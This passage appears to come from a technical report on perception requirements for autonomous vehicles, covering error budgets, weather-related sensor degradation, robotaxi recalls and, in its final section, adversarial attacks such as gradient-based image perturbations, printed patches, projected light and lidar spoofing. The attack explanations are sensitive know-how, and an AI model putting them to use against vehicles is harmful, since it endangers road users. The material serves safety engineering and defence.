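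Engineers could instead count only frames that are far enough apart to provide new evidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) suggests, as a rough assumption, that little correlation remains after a car has driven 10 metres. The network would then have three or four separate chances at detection over the 37 metres in the example, and the miss probability would be between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. This estimate is still too optimistic when the fog covers the whole street.

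Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that the length of gaps in detection matters much more than the share of frames with a detection. A simulated car followed another vehicle while its perception failed intermittently. It avoided more collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases did not help. There is also no fixed rule for when errors in single frames add up to a dangerous sequence. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of repeated errors in locating an oncoming car, which lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and then to an unsafe left turn. The relationship between single errors and such a sequence can change with the weather, so engineers have to work it out for each condition.

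Aviation supplies a worked derivation that shows both the use and the danger of assuming independence. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses seven or more. If each image has an independent miss probability $p$, the probability of failure is

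$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This meets the target as long as $p$ is no more than about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and argues that engineers may assume independence when writing the requirement but not when verifying it. But a network that missed every image of one sign in ten would meet the limit per image while exceeding the limit per taxi operation by a factor of 500. The aircraft's protection therefore comes from the limit per operation, which Pai keeps as a separate requirement.

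Engineers face the same problem when they combine several networks or sensors. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, quote an engineer who divides the task among parallel algorithms and sensors so that it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". This keeps the requirement for each part achievable, but only if the parts fail at different times. For two networks that each miss a share $p$ of pedestrians, with a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the share that both miss is

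$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues found that errors had correlations close to 0.6 even between networks with different designs and separate training data. At 0.6, both networks would miss about 600 pedestrians in a million, so the second network would prevent only 40% of the first one's misses. The experiments used simple image datasets, and the figure may not hold for a camera paired with a lidar. To imitate different sensors, the experiments also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This lowered the correlation, but the benefit was still far smaller than independent networks would provide.

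Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule for combining the detectors' outputs can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. A requirement for a redundant system should therefore limit how often all its parts fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

### Setting an error budget

The encounter miss rate is a better measure than the frame miss rate. It is the share of encounters with a relevant object in which the system fails to recognise the object in time to act. If the car encounters a relevant pedestrian once every 10 km and the manufacturer tolerates one miss every 10 million km, the car has a million encounters for each tolerated miss, so its encounter miss rate must be no higher than 10⁻⁶.

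The tolerated number needs its own justification. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers following ISO 21448 first set an acceptance criterion, which is how much risk is reasonable, and then a validation target, which is the test result that would show they have met it. They can base the criterion on, for example, accident statistics or the record of comparable systems. The European Commission gives the example of one death in ten million hours, which is one in 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. A car that misses a pedestrian every 10 million km would meet that figure only if no more than one miss in 50 were fatal and nothing else ever caused a death. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception. With a tenth, no more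 than one miss in 500 could be fatal, so the illustrative budget of one miss in 10 million km may well be too generous.

The next step is to divide the budget among conditions. If 1% of encounters occur in fog and fog uses up the whole budget, the miss rate in fog can be at most 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. But this would leave no room for any misses in clear weather, at night or in rain. A more realistic division might look like this:

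| Condition | Share of encounters | Share of budget | Highest permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 69% | 20% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Darkness | 20% | 30% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 10% | 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fog | 1% | 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The overall rate is still 10⁻⁶, but it doesn't show that the system is allowed to miss a pedestrian in fog about 86 times as often as one in clear daylight. Engineers who find that unacceptable can give fog a smaller share of the allowed misses, make the car drive more slowly in fog or exclude dense fog from its operational design domain (ODD).

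False alarms need a limit too, since a network that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one. Betschinske and colleagues describe ISO's example for automatic emergency braking. Engineers divide the total distance that vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between such collisions. On average, the system may brake without cause at most once per that distance. This limit is strict because many false stops hurt nobody, but lenient because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision caused by people. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, which is wrong if, for example, a metal bridge on someone's route to work triggers one every morning.

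### Why an attacker needs a different requirement

An error budget works for fog because engineers can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, measure the miss rate in fog and multiply the two. An attacker decides how often a damaging input appears, so deliberate attacks need a worst-case requirement that the network work for every input a specified attacker could produce. The threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can change.

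If the miss-rate budget counted attacks only by their frequency, a manufacturer could release a network that anyone with the right printout could defeat. Attacks do have a frequency. Police record vandalism, insurers set prices for burglary, and a TARA already includes a rough judgement of feasibility. But suppose analysts correctly estimate one patch attack in every 100 million encounters. Even if the patch always worked, it would add only 10⁻⁸ to the miss rate, or 1% of the budget.

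If someone published that printout and attacks became a thousand times more common, the added miss rate would rise to 10⁻⁵, ten times the whole budget, even though the network hadn't changed. The analysts' estimate would have been right only while few people knew about the weakness. Attacks are also harder to predict than burglaries because one weakness makes every car with the same network vulnerable at once.

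The objection is still partly right. No network can withstand every conceivable attacker, since someone who parks a van in front of a pedestrian blocks any camera's view. Engineers have to judge which attacks are likely enough to include. Feasibility ratings can also help them decide which threats to address first. The judgement about likelihood belongs in the threat model, where an assessor can see and challenge it, rather than in a multiplication that makes a serious weakness look negligible.

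Under the same distinction, ordinary stickers, graffiti and dirt can go into the error budget along with the weather, because a child who puts a sticker on a stop sign for fun isn't searching for the network's weaknesses. A pattern that someone designed to fool the network falls under the worst-case requirement.

### What practitioners find hard

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The most common difficulty was breaking down requirements, which 17 of them discussed, according to the extended study, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One described starting from a goal such as colliding no more than "once in a billion hours" and dividing it among smaller and smaller parts of the system. Others said this approach stops working at the neural network. Setting requirements for the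 training data is even harder, because engineers can often estimate how accurate the system must be but not how precisely people must label the images.

One participant asked whether recognising 99% of objects would be good enough. The answer depends on whether that means 99% of encounters or 99% of frames. At 99% of encounters, the network misses one pedestrian in 100, which is 10,000 times the illustrative budget. A per-frame rate can't be compared with the budget without knowing how the misses cluster. Another participant asked how to tell whether a dataset contains enough variety among children, and an error budget doesn't help with that question.

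Some of the practitioners doubted that engineers can write the requirements in advance. One said the team would begin with a rough set and learn through road testing how the car should behave. This makes sense for discovering conditions nobody had thought of, but it becomes dangerous if the team also adjusts the tolerated miss rate to whatever the network achieves.

Requirements can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They found that teams retrain networks and upgrade sensors faster than they revise the written requirements, so the documents gradually stop matching what the system does. Testing and risk analysis also fall behind, and differences between countries' safety tests create more versions to maintain. Both groups of researchers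 recruited largely from the Swedish car industry, and neither measured how often these problems led to unsafe behaviour. Still, the findings are a good reason to tie each requirement to a particular version of the network and its sensors.

### A bad requirement and a better one

Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, show how much a vague requirement leaves for the tester to decide. One of their general rules is that performance must comply with "the allowed worst-case error". To apply it to a network that classifies traffic signs, they chose heavy rain as the worst case and required more than 90% accuracy. The network failed both tests, with an accuracy of about 79% on 2,580 images with simulated rain and about 21% under a digital attack that altered the pixels.

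The 90% limit was only an example, but it meant that a network could fail the test. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that experts would still have to judge whether the simulated rain was realistic. Average accuracy over rainy images also doesn't measure the worst case that an attacker could cause.

A badly written requirement for the pedestrian example might be:

> The system shall reliably detect pedestrians in all weather conditions with an accuracy of at least 99%.

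It gives no speed, distance or deadline, and "all weather" includes fog in which nobody could see. The 99% could refer to frames, images or people. A better version, using the illustrative budget, would be:

> On urban roads, at up to 50 km/h and in fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres, the system shall report the position of every pedestrian who is in the car's path and in open view from 60 metres. It shall do so before the car comes within 25 metres of the pedestrian, and may fail in no more than 2.5 of every 100,000 such encounters.

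The 25 metres are the stopping distance plus a small margin. Testers can count an encounter as a success or a failure without deciding how many good frames make up for a bad one, although showing that the rate is low enough takes a very large number of encounters. A separate requirement would cover attacks:

> No printed pattern of up to 30 by 30 centimetres on a pedestrian's clothing shall cause the system to miss a deadline it would otherwise meet. The attacker may know everything about the network but has no access to the car.

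This version allows no failures, so a single pattern that causes one is enough to show that the system does not comply. The fog requirement depends on the accuracy of the estimate that 1% of encounters occur in fog. If the manufacturer moved the cars to a city where the share was 4%, a network that just met the requirement would use up its entire error budget in fog alone.

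## How weather, light and unfamiliar scenes degrade perception

A network can meet a requirement to detect pedestrians in fog only if its sensors still receive a usable signal from them. Weather can remove that signal, or make it look so different from the training data that the network misreads it. Networks can also fail in clear air when the scene is new. Recent benchmarks measure how blur, darkness and bad weather affect driving networks. In 2026, two robotaxi companies recalled their fleets after one car drove into smoke and another into floodwater.

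### What each sensor loses

When the sun is low, the camera pixels around it reach their maximum value and turn white, so a traffic light in front of the sun can disappear from the image. At night the pixels collect so little light that random noise can hide a person in dark clothing. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, since a car at 50 km/h moves 28 cm in a fiftieth of a second. Dirt or a raindrop on the lens covers the same part of every frame. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's camera-based driver assistance after crashes in glare, fog and dust.

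Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Fog weakens it because the droplets scatter the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance at which about 5% of a light beam remains. At a distance $R$, fog therefore reduces an object's contrast in a daytime camera image, and the strength of its lidar return, to roughly these fractions of their values in clear air:

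$$\text{contrast} \approx e^{-3R/V} \qquad\qquad \text{lidar return} \approx e^{-6R/V}$$

At the visibilities and distances in the fog requirement for pedestrians, the fractions are:

| Visibility | Distance to pedestrian | Camera contrast left | Lidar return left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 60 m | 41% | 17% |
| 200 m | 25 m | 69% | 47% |
| 100 m | 60 m | 17% | 3% |
| 100 m | 25 m | 47% | 22% |

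A sensitive lidar can register a person from a small part of the normal return, so these fractions are not detection rates. Fog also reflects some of the pulse straight back, which the lidar may record as a solid object close to the car. Raindrops and snowflakes create similar false points in empty air. A wet road can deflect pulses away from the car, so the road surface disappears from the data.

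Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar has poor resolution, because the narrowest beam an antenna can form is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 10 cm antenna that is about 2.2 degrees, or 2.3 metres across at a distance of 60 metres, so the radar may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van beside them. Guardrails, manhole covers and bridges also reflect radar, and their reflections can hide a person, who reflects much less than a car. Software can filter out stationary reflections, but it may then discard a pedestrian who is standing still.

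### Lost signals, unfamiliar images and new scenes

If fog weakens a pedestrian's signal until it is lost in the sensor's noise, training cannot restore it. The car needs a different sensor, a lower speed or a smaller operational design domain (ODD).

A network can also fail when an image retains nearly all its information. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) halved the brightness of camera images before feeding them to driving models. Doubling the pixel values would largely undo that change, yet the score of a model called AutoVLA fell by 9 points from 89. This was probably because the images looked unfamiliar, a form of distribution shift that more varied training data can reduce.

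A network can fail in a new scene even when the data is clear and every object is familiar, because it has not learned what the combination means. Waymo recalled cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because the system could fail to recognise the zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Snow can cause all of these problems at once. Flakes block lidar pulses, a white road changes the camera image, and people walk in the street because snow covers the sidewalk. Engineers can show the recorded images to a person to check whether the camera failed to capture the information or the network made an error. If the person can find a pedestrian the network missed, the information was in the image and the network failed to use it. This check works less well for lidar and radar because their raw data is hard for people to read.

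### Benchmarks with simulated corruptions

Most benchmarks simulate bad conditions, which lets researchers compare the same scene with and without them. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this for ordinary photographs in 2019. Later benchmarks for driving include RoboBEV, which added faults such as damaged cameras and lost frames, and Robo3D, which simulated lidar corruptions (Liao, Qi and colleagues, *RoboDriveVLM*, 2025). The newest benchmarks test end-to-end systems.

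Fu and colleagues, from Wuhan University and the carmaker Great Wall Motor, compared vision-language-action models, which plan a car's path and build on networks trained with images and text. They tested the models on 12,146 recorded moments from the NAVSIM dataset. A simulator scored each planned four-second path from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. Other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. The researchers then corrupted every camera image that a model used and measured how many points the model lost.

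| Model | Score on clean images | Loss from blur | Loss from half brightness | Loss from motion blur | Loss from heavy compression | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

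AutoVLA's score on clean images did not indicate how much its performance would drop on corrupted ones. OneVL scored lowest on clean images but lost as little on average as ReCogDrive-8B. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. AutoVLA uses 12 images from three cameras, while ReCogDrive uses one from the front, but the extra images did not prevent AutoVLA's losses when all of them had the same corruption.

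Blur harmed three of the five models more than dimming did. *RoCA* (2025) reports a similar result for another planner, SparseDrive-S, whose paths led to collisions in 0.37% of cases with motion blur and 0.15% in low light.

Engineers cannot put these scores directly into an error budget because a loss of two points could mean slightly worse paths in every scene or a collision in a few. Similar paths can also get very different scores. Fu and colleagues found scenes in which a model's best and worst paths stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

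Liao and colleagues applied fog, snow, rain, darkness, excess brightness and motion blur to the nuScenes driving dataset, each at three severities. They corrupted the lidar data too, except in darkness. They noticed that language-based models sometimes return no valid path, and that the usual error measures leave those cases out. A model that fails completely on the hardest images can therefore appear robust. Their measure, mean corruption collision (MCC), adds a penalty for invalid outputs:

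$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{clean}}}\left(1+\frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the average collision rate and $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid outputs among $n$ samples. Lower values are better, but the penalty for invalid outputs is mild. A model that returned no path half the time and otherwise drove as it did on clean data would score 1.5, which is better than the 2 scored by a model that always returned a path but collided twice as often. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that collides often in clear weather can also score well. Liao and colleagues found that language-based models withstood most sensor corruptions better than other planners, but judged their robustness inadequate.

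*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 camera degradations at five strengths to ten original clips, producing 600 corrupted clips. This is useful for isolating the effect of each degradation, but all 600 clips show the same few streets and pedestrians, so they cover little variety in scenes. Simulated snow also omits the ways pedestrians respond to real snow, such as putting up a hood or walking in the road.

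### Real bad weather and combined sensors

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real camera, lidar and radar recordings from rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models answered about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, prepared with the help of AI models and human checkers, on some 1,300 test frames. In one kind of question, the model had to judge whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable to a particular sensor. Random guessing would score about 33% on these questions. GPT-5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54%, although Gemini had helped refine the labels and questions, which may have favoured it.

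Yan and colleagues conclude that bad weather lowers performance, but their results for Gemini and GPT-5 are mixed. Gemini scored 56% in normal weather, 50% in sleet and 57% in fog. GPT-5 did better in sleet and snow than in normal weather. Some questions may become easier in bad weather, because an object that fog hides completely is simpler to classify than one that is partly visible.

The models were much better at choosing a cautious action than at identifying the hazard. GPT-5 chose a cautious action 92% of the time but identified the high-risk object or area in only 53% of cases. A model could do well on the caution questions by nearly always picking the safest-sounding answer, but a car that did this on a real road might stop constantly.

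Extra sensors helped some models. Adding lidar and radar to the camera raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, from 44% to 49% on questions about where objects are. On separate recordings from nuScenes, lidar raised Qwen's accuracy from 64% to 73% at night and from 56% to 63% in rain. DriveLMM-o1, which its developers had fine-tuned on camera images alone, gained nothing from lidar on those recordings. All the models received the lidar and radar data as top-down images, so a network designed to combine the sensors might gain more.

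A network can also make poor use of the radar it has. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found that disturbing the camera image generally did more damage than disturbing the radar data. The paper links this partly to designs that rely mainly on the camera. The tests did not simulate weather, but a network that relies mainly on the camera would lose much of radar's advantage in fog.

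Degradation can also be uneven, as when spray from a lorry covers one side of the view. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) criticises earlier designs that estimate reliability only for a whole sensor or a whole scene, because they may give less weight to the clear side of the image as well as the obscured side. The best protection is therefore a mix of sensors with different weaknesses and a network that can estimate how reliable each sensor's data is in each part of the scene.

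### The Zoox smoke recall

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet cordoned it off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

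Zoox notified NHTSA on June 25. It spent about two weeks investigating the cause and found no similar events. Its safety committee decided on July 7 to recall all 105 affected robotaxis, and the company filed the recall the next day. As a temporary measure, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. On July 15 it released software intended to improve how the cars detect and respond to heavy smoke.

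The filing describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke", but the field for its cause is blank. Several explanations fit. Smoke scatters visible light and lidar pulses, so the cameras and lidar may have detected little behind it. The network may instead have treated clearly visible smoke as harmless, like steam from a manhole. Or the planner may have lacked a suitable response to smoke on a road without cones. The hard braking suggests that the system recognised a danger late, but all of these explanations are consistent with that.

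New software can make a car stop at heavy smoke, but it cannot make the car detect what the smoke hides. The right response is also hard to specify, because a car that stopped for every cloud of steam or exhaust would block traffic. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official that month criticised a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

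### Floodwater and storms

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

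Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not its depth. Even without the depth, Waymo's system had enough information to treat the road as possibly impassable, so driving on was a mistake. A more accurate water detector would not have prevented this unless Waymo also changed how the car responds to water.

Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) the same day, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Such restrictions work only if the warning comes before the flooding. In Atlanta the following month, a car became stuck before the National Weather Service had issued an alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A journalist from the local newspaper AJC (2026) was in another Waymo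 that got stuck three times during the same storm, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, and also in Texas ahead of forecast storms, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

Stopping for water can also cause trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes during a storm in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said their car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day. None of these accounts includes the number of flooded streets the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them, but they do reveal situations to test.

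### Building a list of conditions

Engineers can start by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into attributes, such as road type, rain or snow, visibility, light, road surface, other road users and the state of the car's own sensors. They divide each attribute into a few levels with measurable limits, for example visibility of 100 to 200 metres. At each level they ask whether the signal still reaches each sensor, whether it looks different from the training data, and whether people or vehicles behave differently. They list any problems they find, along with the perception output each could corrupt.

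| Condition | What changes | Output at risk | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Camera pixels turn white | Colour of a traffic light | Angle between sun and camera |
| Fog | Camera contrast and lidar returns fall | Position of a pedestrian | Visibility in metres |
| Wet snow on the radar cover | Radar signal weakens | Speed of the vehicle ahead | Share of signal lost |
| Standing water | Surface hides the depth | Free space | Depth in centimetres |
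| Smoke at a fire | Smoke hides people and vehicles | Free space and emergency vehicles | Visibility, with and without cones |

A network may work well in low sun or on a wet road, but fail when the two combine and glare from the wet surface hides the lane markings. If test scenes vary in eight attributes with four levels each, there are $4^8$, or 65,536, possible combinations. Instead of testing them all, engineers can choose scenes so that every pair of levels from different attributes appears in at least one. There are 28 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations each, which makes 448 pairs of levels. Each scene covers 28 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough. Engineers still have to use their judgement to add dangerous combinations of three or more conditions.

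### Finding conditions nobody listed

Engineers can find some of the causes missing from their list by starting with a wrong output and working backwards. If the network reports a flooded lane as free, they can ask how water might have got there. Rain will already be on the list, but a broken water main may not be, and restrictions based on weather forecasts would not help with that kind of flood. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would handle a broken water main and received no answer.

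Driving records can also reveal conditions to test. Engineers can search for moments when the lidar detected an object that the camera missed, when a car braked hard without an obvious reason, or when remote staff had to help. Comparing sensors won't reveal a condition that blinds all of them at once, so it cannot replace the other searches. Recalls at other companies are also an easy source of ideas. For example, any robotaxi operator can read the Zoox filing and test how its own cars would respond to a fire scene that isn't marked with cones.

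Engineers can also estimate how incomplete their list is. Suppose they sort $N$ unusual events into kinds, and $n_1$ of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind at

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If a log of 10,000 events includes 40 of a kind seen only once, about one in every 250 further events will be of a new kind. Zoox's statement that the smoke incident was the only one of its kind is therefore not very reassuring, because many one-off events in a log suggest that more will follow. The estimate depends on how finely engineers categorize events. It also assumes that the cars keep driving in similar places and weather, so a company that expands from Las Vegas to a city with snowy winters can't rely on its old estimate.

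## Deliberate attacks on signs, cameras and lidar

An attacker can search for a network's weaknesses and may find a change that people barely notice but that makes the network err. Researchers have used such changes to hide traffic signs, stop simulated cars and create false obstacles in lidar data. But these attacks often don't work on a complete car. In tests on four commercial car models, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect.

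### Why small changes can fool a network

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose each input $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A very simple network multiplies each input by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. In an ordinary digital image, the smallest possible change to an input is 1/255, which is too small for a person to notice.

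An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight by 1/255 and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change then lowers the score a little, and none of them cancel out. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, the score falls by

$$\frac{1}{255}\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a fall of 5.9 takes the network from 95% confidence in a stop sign to 5%.

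Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically shift the score by $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than changes chosen for each pixel. This helps explain why Berghoff and colleagues' traffic-sign networks withstood random noise so much better than small changes chosen separately for each pixel.

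Real networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small changes, so the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each input, can take the place of the weights. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports an imperceptible change to a road image that moved a network's predicted steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees. It also describes "universal" changes, each of which caused errors across most images in a driving recording. These were digital tests on recorded images, and the predictions did not steer a car.

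### How an attacker searches

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step in the direction that the gradient indicates. But the gradient itself changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates each time. This is projected gradient descent, one of the attacks that Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran on small research vehicles. It works as follows:

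1. Set a limit $\epsilon$ on how far any input may move from its original value.
2. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
3. Calculate how the loss, the measure of the network's error, responds to each input.
4. Move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Pull any input that has gone past the limit back to it, and repeat from step 3.

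In symbols, with $\Pi$ standing for the last step, each new image is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

Engineers train a network by adjusting it to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker uses the same calculation to change an image so that the loss increases, leaving the network as it is. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead changes the image to reduce the loss for that answer.

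Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the network is safe, because a better search might find one. For the same reason, tests of a defence need to use attacks designed against it.

### What a printed pattern must survive

To change individual pixels, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access may not need an adversarial example. When Nguyen and colleagues altered the steering commands directly, the vehicle deviated strongly, and the attack required almost no extra computing. A printed adversarial patch requires no access to the car, so it is a more plausible threat on the road.

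A patch covers only part of the image, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like. The attack is difficult because the patch's appearance changes as the car approaches. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 110-degree view records a 30-centimetre pattern as about 40 pixels wide at 5 metres, but only 8 at 25 metres. The viewing angle distorts the pattern, sunlight and shadow change its colours, and the camera blurs it. A printer also cannot reproduce every colour the computer calculates.

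Attackers deal with this by optimising the pattern over many random versions of these changes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, write the aim as

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[P(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(x,t,p))\big]$$

Here $A$ places pattern $p$ in scene $x$ after a random transformation $t$, such as scaling or rotation. The best pattern is the one that most often produces the attacker's chosen answer. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simulator, a patch adjusted for lighting, colour and blur stopped the car, while one optimised without the lighting adjustment did not.

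### Goal, knowledge and access

The same network can look secure or defenceless depending on the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

| | Less capable attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cause any error | Cause a chosen error, such as a left turn |
| Knowledge | Has only a similar, public network | Has the network's weights and the rest of the code |
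| Access | Can place a printed pattern by the road | Can alter data inside the car |

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the network's weights and black-box if not. Some black-box attackers can send the network inputs and observe its outputs. An attacker who can't do this can still compute the attack on a similar network, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. *AD$^2$* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the target.

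A black-box test is closer to what a stranger could do today, but a white-box test is a better basis for a requirement that has to hold for years. In that time, an employee could leak the weights or someone could extract them. Even with the weights, an attacker may fail, because they may know nothing about the software that turns the network's output into steering.

### Signs, road markings and light

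Most attacks on traffic signs either hide a real sign from the network or make it report one that isn't there. Attackers can hide a sign with stickers or create a false one with a poster. Altered road surfaces can also mislead lane-keeping software. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Sato and colleagues in which such a surface caused a lane departure in less time than a driver takes to react. In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues caused large steering deviations in small vehicles by projecting false lane lines onto the floor.

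Projected light leaves nothing behind when the attacker switches it off. Near-infrared light is also invisible to people, although some cameras can detect it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested such attacks on signs, including from a car driving past at 10 and 30 km/h. Success varied with the camera's distance and position in the lane, so an attack that works from one spot may fail during a normal approach.

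Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself. Sound can blur the image by disturbing the motion sensors that stabilise it, and electromagnetic signals can add coloured stripes, as *AD$^2$* describes. These attacks resemble the natural corruptions in weather benchmarks, except that an attacker can choose when they happen.

### False echoes in lidar

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse that returns after a 200-nanosecond round trip indicates an object 30 metres away. A spoofing attack sends the sensor false pulses at chosen moments. If one arrives 50 nanoseconds after the sensor fires and the sensor accepts it, the data will contain a point 7.5 metres away, even if nothing is there.

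*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that replaying spoofed signals created no obstacle in Baidu's Apollo driving software, because the signals produced far fewer points than a real vehicle, over a much narrower angle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considered attacks designed to create a false vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, and noted that in Apollo's simulator such an object could make a fast-moving car brake hard.

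Newer lidar sensors are harder to fool. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles. They conclude that objects closer than 5 metres remain hard to fake against modern lidar and robust detectors, partly because sensors now check the timing of pulses or encode them. But a false object farther away that seems to move may still lead the prediction software to forecast a collision and the planner to brake. This depends on whether the car gives more weight to its lidar than to its camera.

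Spoofing can also make a car miscalculate its own position, which it finds by matching lidar data to a map. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three common positioning algorithms. Earlier attacks often failed in cities, where buildings provide many features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem but found that checking against the car's motion sensors exposed the attack.

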